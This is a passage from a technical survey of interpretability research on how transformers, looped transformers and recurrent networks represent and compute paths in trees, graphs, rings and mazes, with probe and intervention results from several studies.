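A transformer usually receives a graph or a maze as a list of tokens, whereas the maze networks and the Sokoban agent take in a picture of a grid. The transformer moves information between tokens by attention. At each layer, an attention head assigns each position a set of weights over the positions it can read from, and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. The weights depend on what the positions hold at that layer, so a head can copy from wherever a particular node's name occurs.

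Attention can connect distant tokens in a single layer, but finding a path can still take several layers because one lookup often needs the result of another. For example, a head can't look up a node's grandparent until an earlier layer has identified the parent.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, examined a small transformer they trained to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 nodes, with at most two children per node. The input lists the 15 edges, each as a parent followed by its child, then the goal (always a leaf) and the root. The network outputs the path from the root to the goal one node at a time. It has six layers with one attention head each, and about 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It cannot have memorised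 the answers, because about 2 × 10²⁰ such trees exist.

The network finds the path from the goal's end:

1. In layer 1, the head copies each parent's name to the position of its child. It also copies the goal's name to the last position, where the next node of the path has to appear.
2. In layer 2, the head at the last position finds the child position that matches the goal, and copies the parent's name from there.
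3. Each later layer repeats the lookup with the node that the previous layer delivered.

The last position therefore gains one node per layer, up to five edges above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. One of their example trees has a path of nine edges, from root 14 to goal 13.

```
14 -- 11 -- 1 -- 3 -- 0 -- 4 -- 2 -- 7 -- 15 -- 13
 |
10 -- 5 -- 12 -- 9 -- 8 -- 6
```

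Layer 1 brings node 13 to the last position, and layers 2 to 6 would add nodes 15, 7, 2, 4 and 0. Node 0 is still four edges below the root, so climbing from the goal cannot by itself determine whether the first move should be to 11 or 10.

Probes support the first step of this account. At the child positions, a probe that had to name the whole edge scored an F1 of 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it. To test the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of activation patching. If the head in layer ℓ delivers the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, then its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place, however much they differ elsewhere. They swapped the outputs and scored the result as

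(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where each L is a loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. L_random belongs to a model that gives every token the same score. A result of 1 means that the swap did no harm, and 0 means that it left the network no better than uniform guessing.

For paths of up to five edges, the score was close to 1 for every head. On longer paths, the account still explained most of what the heads in the first four layers do, but the same swaps in layers 5 and 6 made the network give wrong answers with high confidence, so those two layers evidently do something else at that distance.

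### Stretches of path prepared before the goal appears

Each position in this transformer can copy only from earlier ones, and the goal comes after the edge list, so no position in the list can depend on the goal. Yet some of these positions also climb the tree, starting from other nodes. Brinkmann and colleagues call them register tokens. They are mostly commas and other tokens that hold nothing the task still needs. A register's starting node depends mainly on its place in the list. For example, the register at position 36 usually starts from node 6, whatever the tree.

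In the tree above, suppose that one register starts from node 2 and another from node 3. (These starting points are invented.) By the end of layer 4, three stretches exist side by side:

- **Last position:** 13, 15, 7, 2
- **First register:** 2, 4, 0, 3
- **Second register:** 3, 1, 11, 14

Layer 5 can copy the first register's stretch to the last position, because both contain node 2. Layer 6 can then add the second register's stretch at node 3. Together, the six layers cover all nine edges, and 11 is the correct move.

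A probe read the stretches of path stored in the registers after layer 4 with an F1 of about 0.93. To test whether the network uses them, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the registers' activations there with those from another tree. The swap didn't change the predictions when the goal was up to four edges away and hardly changed them at five, but it had a large effect at greater distances, as expected under the merging account.

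Besides the merged stretches, layers 5 and 6 also influence long paths by raising the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own, since a leaf other than the goal is a dead end. For each edge that doesn't start at the current node, these layers raise the parent's score and lower the child's. This rule helps in many trees but not in the one above, where 10 and 11 both have children. The 99.7% accuracy therefore includes an unknown share of informed guesses.

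The detailed analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the training lists were shuffled. Preliminary checks on other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different registers. The task is also easier because each node has only one parent, so a climb from the goal never reaches a fork and the network has no alternatives to compare or choices to undo. It prepares stretches of path that it may not need, but it selects among them by matching a node's name, without estimating which would be better.

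### Merging sets of reachable nodes

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim and He, 2024) uses graphs whose edges have directions and never form a cycle, and in which a node can have several parents as well as several children. Given a start and a goal, the transformer outputs only the next node on a path between them. The main model has six layers with one attention head each, and its positions can copy from anywhere in the input. The paper measures difficulty by the lookahead, which is roughly the number of steps from the start that a solver has to examine to tell the right branch from the others.

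In the proposed mechanism, each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from it within some number of steps. At each layer, the position adds the set stored at a node on the boundary of its own set. This is called path-merging because it joins two known stretches of path into a longer one.

```
0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7 → 8
```

At first, each position stores its own node and the next one. The table shows how the set stored at node 0 grows if each merge doubles its reach, and how it would grow if each layer added one node.

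| Layers of merging | Doubling | Single extension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| 1 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| 2 | 0–4 | 0–3 |
| 3 | 0–8 | 0–4 |
| 4 | | 0–5 |
| 5 | | 0–6 |
| 6 | | 0–7 |
| 7 | | 0–8 |

Doubling takes three merges, compared with seven when extending one step at a time. The third merge works only because node 4 already stores 4 to 8, which it built from the sets of nodes 5 and 6 in the first two merges. All positions therefore have to extend their sets at the same time, including those for nodes that turn out to be irrelevant. This is like a flood-fill started from every node at once, except that the reach can double each round.

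The sets record which nodes are reachable but not their order, so no position needs to hold a route. To answer, the network only has to find a neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal.

### How the merges came to light

Performance alone rules out the slower procedure. The best six-layer model was nearly perfect at lookaheads up to 20, while extending one step per layer, even from both ends, would cover at most 12. To find out what the model does instead, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed its computation separately for each input:

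1. Starting at the last layer, they set single attention weights to zero or to the largest value in their row, and kept those that clearly lowered the score of the model's answer. They then worked back to the earlier weights that affect these.
2. For each copying operation they kept, they tested which facts it depends on. They replaced a node's name with an unused one, or removed the information about a token's place in the list, and checked whether the operation's weight would change.
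3. They assembled the operations from the first layer upwards, keeping only those whose required facts had already reached the positions involved and which led to the output.

They counted an input as explained if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken chain of merges led from that node's position in the first layer to the last position in the last layer. They tested 2,000 inputs, 100 per lookahead. Path-merging explained almost all the examples for the trained models, and the method did not find path-merging in a network with random weights. This control is important because the procedure relies on hand-set thresholds and discards operations that do not fit the proposed scheme.

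The method shows that merges connect the path to the answer, but it discards other rules of thumb, so these could operate alongside the merges, as Saparov and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't rewrite a stored set and check that the answer changed to match, the kind of test that made the Sokoban arrows convincing.

The model often merged sets that were not the largest available at that layer. Five doublings reach 32 steps, so a six-layer model can cover 20 without merging efficiently. The inefficient merging may explain why a model trained only on lookaheads up to 12 managed 13 and 14 but nothing longer. If it had doubled its reach at every layer, 16 would have been no harder than 12.

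### Training graphs, graph size and model size

The mechanism appeared only with suitable training data. Saparov and colleagues trained copies of the model on 883 million examples from each of three sources:

- **Random graphs.** Most have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and longer ones become exponentially rarer. The model did badly even at lookahead 5.
- **Star graphs**, in which chains of equal length radiate from the start. The model did reasonably well on the balanced graphs below, but less well on random ones.
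- **Balanced graphs**, in which all lookaheads are equally common and extra nodes and edges remove shortcuts. The model was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph.

Without the extra nodes and edges, a model could recognise the start as the only node with no incoming edge, for example.

Among eight-layer models trained from 14 random starting points per graph size, the share that learned the training task shrank towards zero as the maximum graph size grew. Larger models didn't help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, they found a mediocre solution faster, but their size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to find the correct one. Letting a three-layer model write out a depth-first search step by step removed the need for many layers, but that model also struggled as graphs grew.

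Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers would not solve search with standard training. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, which comes from small models trained from scratch on one task. They also suggested that a curriculum, which orders or mixes problems by difficulty, might help.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, found that the mix of difficulties does matter. They trained an eight-layer transformer on star graphs with branches of a single length, so it never saw easier problems. It learned to pick the right branch when the branches had three nodes but failed at four, and extra layers or heads didn't help. The model first learned to name any neighbour of the start, then either found the whole method or memorised its training graphs. A partly correct method doesn't lower the training loss when all branches have the same length, but when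 lengths are mixed, a method that works for two steps does lower it and needs only one more repetition to work for three.

When the small model succeeded with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the path between target and start and moved backwards along it. When the model failed, its attention was spread evenly over the branches. Xu and colleagues call the successful pattern backtracking, but it is the same kind of backward climb as in the tree network, and the model removes no failed routes. They didn't intervene on this pattern, so the evidence is weaker than for the tree network.

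### How far a layer can reach

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) makes the relation between depth and path length more exact. It proves that a transformer with d layers can decide whether two nodes are connected in any graph with up to 2^((d−20)/2) nodes, so 40 layers would be enough for 1,024 nodes. The construction checks whether each pair of nodes is joined by a path of length at most 2, then 4, then 8 and so on, using two layers for each doubling.

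Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, showed that a simplified transformer can triple its reach at every layer. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and a 1 for each node paired with itself. The edges have no direction, so A is symmetric. Their attention layer computes

Attn(h) = (1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) h

where h holds the activations, n is the number of nodes, W holds the weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If h is A and W leaves it unchanged, the result is A·A·A/n, whose entries are positive exactly when two nodes are at most three steps apart. The next layer cubes this again and reaches nine steps, so two layers would be enough for the eight-edge chain. In general, L layers reach 3^L steps, and Ye and colleagues proved that no non-negative weights do better on every graph.

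This limit explains one way training data can mislead a network. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, even though no path in those graphs is longer than nine steps. For the simplified transformer, they proved that graphs with paths beyond its reach push training towards a shortcut, treating two nodes as connected if both have many edges. Graphs within its reach push training towards the merging algorithm. When they removed the graphs with longer paths from the training data, both the simplified and the ordinary transformers learned the algorithm.

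If a transformer can write out each step, it can build the path in its output instead of across its layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a one-layer transformer that finds paths in trees this way. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) proves that two layers are enough for a written-out depth-first search on directed graphs, with a size that grows almost in proportion to the number of nodes. A one-layer transformer would need a size that grows with the square of that number.

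Further layers let the network look ahead before it writes each step. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, or nine steps with six layers. Each added layer doubles the radius of the sets it propagates. Ma and Sojoudi proved that gradient-based training can find the two-layer version, given suitable data. The deeper versions are constructions, so they show that transformers can merge sets in this way, but not that they learn to do so in training.

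### Transformers that hold a map of the maze

The evidence that paths grow longer from layer to layer comes from a few small transformers working on abstract graphs. Other transformers also find paths, but researchers have not seen this growth inside them.

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on mazes written as a shuffled list of connected cells, followed by the start, the goal and the path. Their best model output exactly the right path on 82.4% of new 6×6 mazes without loops. They also trained linear probes to predict whether each side of each cell has a wall, using only the activations at the marker token just before the path. The probes worked best at layer 2, so a map of the whole maze is available early in the network. The probes' average accuracy is somewhat inflated because the outer walls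 never change.

In a smaller model trained on mazes without forks, one late attention head copied mostly from cells one step away along the maze. Such a head could help the model follow a corridor, but it doesn't explain how the model picks the right corridor at a fork. The larger model struggled more with this choice, predicting the first step from the start correctly in 86.7% of the mazes, compared with 98.0% for a random cell along the path. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and leave the question of how the model turns its map into a route for future work.

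Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) went further in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* by editing the models' internal map of the maze. They studied two six-layer models that solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. In the first layer, some heads copy the names of two connected cells to the semicolon that follows them in the list of connections. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. In one model, each connection had its own feature, while the other also used a general feature that marked semicolons.

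Switching on a connection's feature made the models act as if the connection existed, though not every time. In the model with the general feature, this worked in 35% of cases. Adding connections worked better than removing them, and removal failed completely in that model because the test inputs were longer than any it had seen in training. Adding a connection leaves the old route open, so a model whose path changed to use the new connection was choosing between two open routes. Dead-end filling would have kept both routes. The edits show that the models use the map, but Spies and colleagues did not trace how later layers use it to choose a path.

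### Shortest paths from distances between edges

*Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, found in a two-layer transformer trained to output shortest paths in graphs with up to ten nodes. The first layer gives each edge an embedding, a list of numbers, at the marker that follows that edge in the input. In the second layer, some attention heads copy from the edges that touch the current node, and others copy from the edges that touch the target. For each node it outputs, the model then appears to choose the edge at the current node whose embedding is closest to that of an edge at the target.

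These embeddings resemble a known construction. Treat each edge as a point, and link two points if their edges share a node. The Laplacian of this new graph is a matrix with the number of neighbours of each point on the diagonal and −1 for each linked pair. Its eigenvector for the smallest non-zero eigenvalue gives each edge a number, and linked edges tend to get similar numbers. For the eight edges of the chain above, these are, up to scale:

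0.98, 0.83, 0.56, 0.20, −0.20, −0.56, −0.83, −0.98

Suppose the target is node 8, whose only edge has the number −0.98. At node 3, the edge back to node 2 has 0.56 and the edge on to node 4 has 0.20. Since 0.20 is closer to −0.98, the rule picks node 4. The model doesn't work out the route before it starts to output it, but chooses each step by comparing distances. Cohen and colleagues use a variant that adjusts for the number of neighbours.

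In the model with four heads, the distances between embeddings had a correlation of 0.92 with the distances from the eigenvectors. Cohen and colleagues then programmed the rule using eigenvectors in place of the network, and it solved 99.32% of the test problems, compared with 99.42% for the transformer. They also predicted that a model would fail if it had fewer numbers per position than the graph had edges. On graphs with up to 45 edges, models with 64 numbers per position learned the task and a model with 32 failed. A model with 32 learned the task when the graphs had at most 25 edges.

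The case is good but has gaps. The rule and the model have similar accuracies, but that doesn't show they fail on the same problems, which was the main evidence for dead-end filling in DT-Net. The programmed rule needed only one eigenvector for about 80% of the graphs, and Cohen and colleagues added more for the others until it worked, so its 99.32% accuracy may overstate how good it is. Any method that stores every edge separately would also need enough numbers per position. Cohen and colleagues report no experiment that moved an edge's embedding and checked whether the path changed.

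They found no sign of a step-by-step method like the one in the tree network. The learning curve is consistent with this, since accuracy on paths of three nodes, four nodes and more improved together, whereas a method that extends a route one step at a time might be expected to learn short paths first. Two layers don't by themselves rule out merging, because the simplified transformer of Ye and colleagues covers nine steps in two layers, and no shortest path between ten nodes is longer than that. However, that transformer receives the whole connection table at once and decides only whether two nodes are connected.

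### Foraging models and shortest-path models

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained copies of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, on 4×4 grids whose cells have random names. A foraging model learned to continue random walks, written as alternating directions and cell names. A shortest-path model received a walk that visited every cell once, then had to output a shortest route between two cells. They made a third model by training the shortest-path model further on partial random walks.

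To find out when a model stops needing the record of its past moves, researchers set the activations of all past direction tokens to zero at the input to one layer at a time. The foraging model then had to complete loops of 4 to 12 moves. It almost always failed after zeroing in the early layers, and always succeeded after zeroing at layer 8 or later. Probes could also read a cell's coordinates accurately from about layer 8. By then, the model had combined the moves into a map it could use without the direction tokens.

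A later deletion might be expected to harm any model less, since the model has had more time to copy the information elsewhere, so the sudden jump is the more informative part of the result. The two shortest-path models recovered only gradually and depended on the direction tokens throughout. They also performed worse on new grids. The first shortest-path model solved 100% of problems like its training examples but only 3.6% of paths between opposite edges of a 5×5 grid, while the foraging model predicted 98.3% of next steps on 5×5 grids.

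Neither result shows how a route forms. The foraging model has no goal to plan for. The shortest-path models have one, but the deletions measure how long they rely on the walk. A gradual recovery would fit both a route that grows across layers and one that appears all at once in the last layer. Baumgartner and colleagues describe the middle layers as largely a black box and did not explain mechanistically why the shortest-path models fail.

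*From Memories to Maps* (2025) tests whether a transformer plans a route when it learns to reach a reward in an unfamiliar grid or tree-shaped maze. The model's input includes a record of earlier steps in the maze. If the model planned a path from its current location to the reward, its choice should depend on the remembered locations in between. Tests that removed the memories of those locations found no sign of this in either kind of maze, and the paper concludes that the model does not rely on path planning.

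## Looped transformers that follow a chain of links

Most of the transformers in the previous section had separate weights in every layer. A looped transformer instead applies the same block of layers several times, and each pass is a tick. As in the recurrent maze networks, sharing weights favours a repeated operation, which here could be finding the next node in the chain.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats a language model that writes out its reasoning as a loop that adds one token per pass, and proves that a looped transformer can carry out the same steps in its activations. But training may not find this solution. Shared weights also don't force the network to take one step per pass, because the block receives different activations each time and can process them differently.

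In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to answer questions that chain several facts together. Looped transformers could answer questions with longer chains than any in training if they ran for more ticks, while ordinary ones struggled. Too many ticks made the answers worse. These behavioural results suggest that looped transformers repeat a step, but don't show what happens at each tick.

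### Sixteen nodes in a ring

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which every intermediate result is known. Sixteen nodes form a ring in random order. The input lists the links in shuffled order, then gives a start node and a number of hops H, and the network has to output the node reached after H hops.

```
3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9 → ...
```

With start 3 and H = 4, the answer is 9. The training examples did not label the nodes in between. Training began with single hops and gradually extended to all values of H from 1 to 15.

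The main looped network runs a block of four layers for eight ticks. Sesodia and colleagues compared it with an ordinary 32-layer transformer, which does the same number of layer computations but has eight times as many weights. A run counted as successful only if accuracy reached 80% at every value of H. The learning rate in the table sets the size of the weight changes at each training step.

| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 ticks | Ordinary, 32 layers |
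|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The result in the first row depends on the learning rate. At 0.0003 the two designs are nearly equal, so an ordinary transformer can represent a solution. Looping made a solution easier to find in training, across a wider range of learning rates. At the highest rate, the ordinary network also succeeded in two of five runs when the training loss included its predictions at layers 8, 16 and 24 as well as at the final layer.

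The number of ticks also mattered. At the highest rate, 8 layers run for 4 ticks and 2 layers run for 16 ticks each succeeded in at least four of five runs, while 16 layers run for 2 ticks never succeeded.

Besides sharing weights, the looped networks differed from the ordinary ones by receiving a learned signal for the current tick and starting with some weights at zero. Three of four runs still succeeded without the tick signal, but the starting weights may account for part of the gap between the designs. On rings of 32 nodes, the looped network solved the first six hops in one of three runs and at most one hop in the other two. The ordinary network never solved more than one.

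### A staircase of readable nodes

To see when each node appears, Sesodia and colleagues trained a linear probe for each hop after every layer. The probes read the activations at the position just before the answer. A node counted as readable when the probe beat a control trained on shuffled labels by 50 percentage points. The table gives the first layer where each node was readable for H = 4, at the rate where both designs work. Layers are counted across ticks, so layer 8 of the looped network is the end of tick 2.

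| Network and run | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, run 1 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped, run 2 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped, run 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Ordinary, run 1 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, run 2 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, run 3 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

In the looped network, the nodes become readable to the probes in order, a few layers apart, a pattern Sesodia and colleagues call a staircase. In the first run of the ordinary network, nothing is readable for 25 layers, and then all four nodes appear between layers 26 and 30. That is still roughly one hop per layer, so the ordinary network may also work step by step at the end. Its earlier layers could be preparing stretches of the ring at other positions, as in path-merging, but the probes would miss this because they read only one position.

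The pace of the staircase depends on how many ticks the network has. For H = 8:

- **16 ticks:** two of three runs advance about one hop per tick and finish by tick 12. The third answers correctly although hops 2 to 7 never become readable.
- **8 ticks:** the first hop takes about two ticks, and the network later catches up by making two hops in one tick.
- **4 ticks:** the network makes several hops within a single tick.

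Training fits the walk into the ticks available, so the amount of reasoning done in one tick can vary. The staircase is the usual result, but other patterns can also give right answers.

The logit lens also shows the walk in one run of the eight-tick network. If the loop stops after tick t, the network outputs the node at hop t, with a probability that rises from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7. The probes can still read a node for about two ticks after the walk has passed it, but the output stage gives it almost no probability. The lens tracked the walk in only one run for each number of ticks, and in the others it showed only the final answer.

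### Swapping the state halfway

Sesodia and colleagues then tested whether the answer depends on these activations. They ran the network on two prompts with the same ring and H but different start nodes. After a chosen tick, they replaced the first prompt's activations at the probed position and at the first digit of the answer with those from the second prompt, then ran the remaining ticks. With H = 6, every answer matched the second prompt's in two of three runs when they made the replacement after tick 2 or later. In the third run, this happened when they made it after tick 6 or later.

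This shows that the answer depends on the activations at those two positions, but not that it depends on the intermediate node, because activations that held only the second prompt's start node could give the same result. A stricter test used two different rings with the same start node. If the copied activations meant "the walk is now at node 6", the network should continue from node 6 in the ring in its own prompt. It did so in at most 19% of cases in one run, and no more often than chance (about 6%) in the other four. The state therefore seems tied to the ring it came from.

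Two other studies provide the missing evidence for similar networks. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) used a six-tick network released by Kohli and colleagues. Its links are facts stored in the weights, and the prompt gives only a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, as in "the employer of the sister of X". On ten-hop chains, they replaced, at one token, only the part of the activations that a probe reads as the current entity. When they did this at ticks 2 to 5, the network gave the answer reached from the new entity in 79–97% of cases, far more often than after random changes of the same size. When the replacement came from a chain that had reached the same entity through other relations, the network still gave the original answer in over 99.5% of cases. So the later ticks use the current entity,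 however the network reached it.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied a small looped network that keeps the current entity at one fixed position. When they replaced that position's activations with those from another chain, the network applied the original chain's next relation to the copied entity, even at hops beyond those in training. The stricter ring test was meant to detect this behavior.

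### How far each tick goes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, found the same link between pace and available ticks on a different task. The input is a list of operations, such as ways of rearranging four objects, and at each position i the network outputs the combined effect of the first i operations. The correct answers spread from the start of the list at a steady speed, which depends on how many ticks the network was given in training for a list of length n.

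| Ticks allowed in training | Positions solved per tick |
|---|---|
| 2n | 0.51 |
| n | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4.00 |

Networks trained with few ticks could benefit from extra ones. On lists of 32 operations, for which training had allowed about eight ticks, one group of networks was right at 69% of positions after 8 ticks and 97% after 16, but only 78% after 48. To check that the moving front produces the answers, Zhang and colleagues disturbed the activations at single positions and ticks. The errors spread only to later positions, and positions that the front had already passed were unaffected.

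A faster method doubles its reach in each round, as path-merging does, and would need five rounds for 32 operations. Ordinary transformers learn methods of this sort on related tasks, but the looped networks did not, even when given the position information the faster method would need. Zhang and colleagues conclude that weight sharing steers training towards the slower, serial method. Their own comparison is less clear-cut, because networks with separate weights did worse on long lists when the total number of weights was equal, but slightly better when they could have more.

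### Freezing a cell that already has its answer

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, tested whether it is safe to stop computing part of an answer once that part is right. They used another task with one correct next step. The input is a table describing a machine with four to eight states, with entries such as "in state A, symbol 0 leads to state B", followed by up to 32 symbols. The network has to output the machine's state after each symbol.

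The answer for symbol k first becomes correct at tick k. To test whether later steps use that answer, Zhou and colleagues replaced the activations at position 8 after tick 8 with those from another input. In each of ten networks, the output then followed the other input's path exactly for the remaining 24 symbols in all 237 test cases.

These networks don't necessarily keep the answers they compute. Networks trained only on the last answer at tick 32 were always right at tick 32, but only 22% of the time at tick 64. When training instead scored one randomly chosen position per example, 99.8% of the last answers were still right at tick 64.

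Zhou and colleagues froze each position when its answer first appeared, by storing its activations at that tick and restoring them after every later one. Positions without an answer continued to update. Even in the networks that kept their answers, this cut accuracy on the last symbol from 100% to 4.1%. Waiting two more ticks before freezing raised it to 99.8%, while networks trained with a different method needed to wait four ticks. Saving the answers outside the network, without changing its activations, did no harm.

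Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment on a maze network that Bansal and colleagues had released, freezing each pixel after the last tick at which its output would normally change, or a few ticks later. The network had been trained to avoid overthinking, and it solves all 32 of the 9×9 test mazes at every tick from 25 to 120.

| When each pixel froze | 9×9 mazes solved (of 32) | 33×33 mazes solved (of 32) |
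|---|---|---|
| Never | 32 | 19 |
| When its answer arrived | 0 | 0 |
| 1 tick later | 3 | 0 |
| 2 ticks later | 28 | 2 |
| 4 ticks later | 32 | 18 |

This is a small test of one trained network, and its output layers combine neighbouring pixels, so a frozen pixel's answer can still change. Such changes affected only about 3% of the frozen pixels, too few to explain the jump from 0 to 32. Dead-end filling suggests a possible reason. A dead-end cell has to pass its mark to its neighbour, and the network may already output "not route" for the cell before the mark is strong enough for the neighbour to respond. Zhou and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

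So in the plans from earlier sections, a probe may be able to read an arrow or a node before the network can build on it. A network can also lose the ability to build on something that a probe can still read. In one of Liang and colleagues' networks, an entity that had gone through extra ticks was still readable 96.9% of the time, but its score for producing the next entity had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding one fixed vector to its activations restored the score to 0.698.

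### Looped language models

Larger looped networks trained on ordinary text give much weaker evidence of a step per tick. Huginn-3.5B, a language model with 3.5 billion weights, repeats a block of four layers. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave it sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to answer without writing any steps. If it worked out 6 before 7, the logit lens should show 6 rising first. In 67 sums that Huginn got right, the intermediate result and the final answer rose together in the first few ticks, with the final answer ranked higher. This ranking briefly reversed around tick 6 in most examples, which Lu and colleagues could not explain.

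Extra ticks didn't replace written reasoning either. On school maths problems, Huginn's accuracy without written steps rose from 3.1% at 4 ticks to 4.9% at 32 and then levelled off, while its accuracy with written steps was 24.9%.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may have missed hidden steps. Applied to the last layer of Huginn's block, it gave words such as "friendships", but the same activations gave digits when they first went through the network's own final layers. Sesodia and colleagues add that in their ring networks, probes found steps that the lens missed in most runs. They also note that the number of ticks varied during Huginn's training, so the network had no fixed number to spread its steps over.

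Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied how activations change over many ticks in four looped language models. In Huginn and two others, each layer of the block soon settles into its own stable state, so every tick repeats the same cycle. In the fourth, Ouro, the activations keep drifting. In every model except Huginn, each tick resembles a complete pass through an ordinary transformer, mixing information between tokens early in the block and refining the prediction of the next word towards the end. Probes that answered multiple-choice questions from Huginn's activations became more accurate over about ten ticks and then stopped improving.

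Ouro's computation looks more like repeated refinement than following a chain link by link. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that an edit changes what Ouro computes only if it is repeated at every remaining tick, which suggests that Ouro rebuilds much of its state each time. But a stable cycle late in the run doesn't rule out step-by-step work earlier. Zhang and colleagues show that once the activations have settled, skipping a tick or comparing two ticks gives the same result whatever the network did before.

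Looping may also matter less in language models than in the ring task. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) cites a comparison in which looped models pretrained from scratch had no reasoning advantage over ordinary models of equal depth. Unlike the ring task, most text doesn't have a single correct next step at each point.

### Nothing to choose between

Each node in the ring has one successor, so the network never has two candidates to compare. The staircase is therefore clear evidence of step-by-step computation, but not of search. The nodes along the walk are not quite a plan in the sense used here either, because the network outputs only the last node and doesn't act along the way.

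The ring does offer one choice, the direction of travel. Twelve hops forward lead to the same node as four hops backward, so a network that compared the two directions could take the shorter one. Sesodia and colleagues probed one run of the 16-tick network with H = 12 and found that it took the longer route. All twelve forward nodes were clearly readable, with selectivity between 0.92 and 0.96, while the three nodes on the backward route reached at most 0.29.

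Following a chain also doesn't require the network to learn to drop a failed route, and Liang and colleagues found little sign that their networks repaired mistakes. When one made a mistake on a long chain, later ticks built on the wrong entity and didn't recover the correct chain. In the network that keeps the current entity at one position, each new entity overwrites the last, so the network has no earlier entity to return to.

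## Recurrent models that output a whole route at every internal step

Some recurrent models output a complete answer after every internal step, so researchers can watch the answer change without the probes they needed to see which node a looped transformer had reached. If a model is refining its answer, the errors shrink from step to step and the correct parts stay correct. If it is guessing repeatedly, it replaces large parts of the answer at once, the errors don't shrink steadily, and a late attempt is no more likely to succeed than an early one.

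### Attention that moves along the corridor

Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Thought Machines*, describe a network from the company Sakana AI, the CTM for short. Each of its 2,048 neurons has its own small network, which computes the neuron's next activation from its last 25 inputs. To produce an answer, the CTM compares the neurons' histories. If z_i(τ) is the activation of neuron i at tick τ, the synchronisation of neurons i and j at tick t is, up to scaling,

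S_ij(t) = Σ_{τ ≤ t} z_i(τ) · z_j(τ)

which is large if the two neurons have tended to be active together. Learned weights can reduce the influence of older ticks. Some of these numbers produce the output, and others determine which part of the image the network's attention reads next.

In the maze task, the CTM receives a picture of a 39×39 maze and runs for 75 ticks. At every tick it outputs 100 moves, each left, right, up, down or wait. Darlow and colleagues chose this format to rule out the local methods that are enough for the convolutional maze networks, which only label pixels. They also left out position labels, so the network can't select part of the image by its coordinates.

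In the examples shown, attention starts near the beginning of the route and moves along the corridor until it reaches the goal. One maze had a route much longer than 100 moves. When the network ran for twice as many ticks as in training, attention continued along the rest of the route, which no training signal had covered. This is the paper's best evidence that the ticks repeat one operation, although it comes from single examples. No experiment redirected the attention to check whether the route changes with it. The list of moves doesn't feed into the next tick, so it works like a built-in probe.

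### What the loss rewards

According to Sakana AI's *Introducing Continuous Thought Machines*, nobody explicitly designed the network to trace the path. That is true of its attention, since the training loss doesn't score where the network attends. But the loss does favour routes that grow from the start, because at each tick it counts only the correct moves before the network's first mistake and the five moves that follow them.

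Training partly explains why the route grows outwards from the start. If the first 12 moves are right at tick 30, the loss for that tick covers moves 1 to 17 and ignores the other 83. The network therefore gains nothing from working out the end of the route first, and training extends the correct stretch from the start. The loss doesn't require the route to lengthen from one tick to the next, because each maze's score comes from only two ticks, the one with the lowest loss and the one at which the network is most certain. But a network that has learned the first 17 moves can most easily add more by continuing from there, and later ticks give it time to do so.

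The loss can't explain everything, because Darlow and colleagues also trained LSTMs with it, and the best one began to fail on routes longer than about 20 moves. Training a CTM without this loss would show how much of the growth comes from it, but their maze experiments don't include that test.

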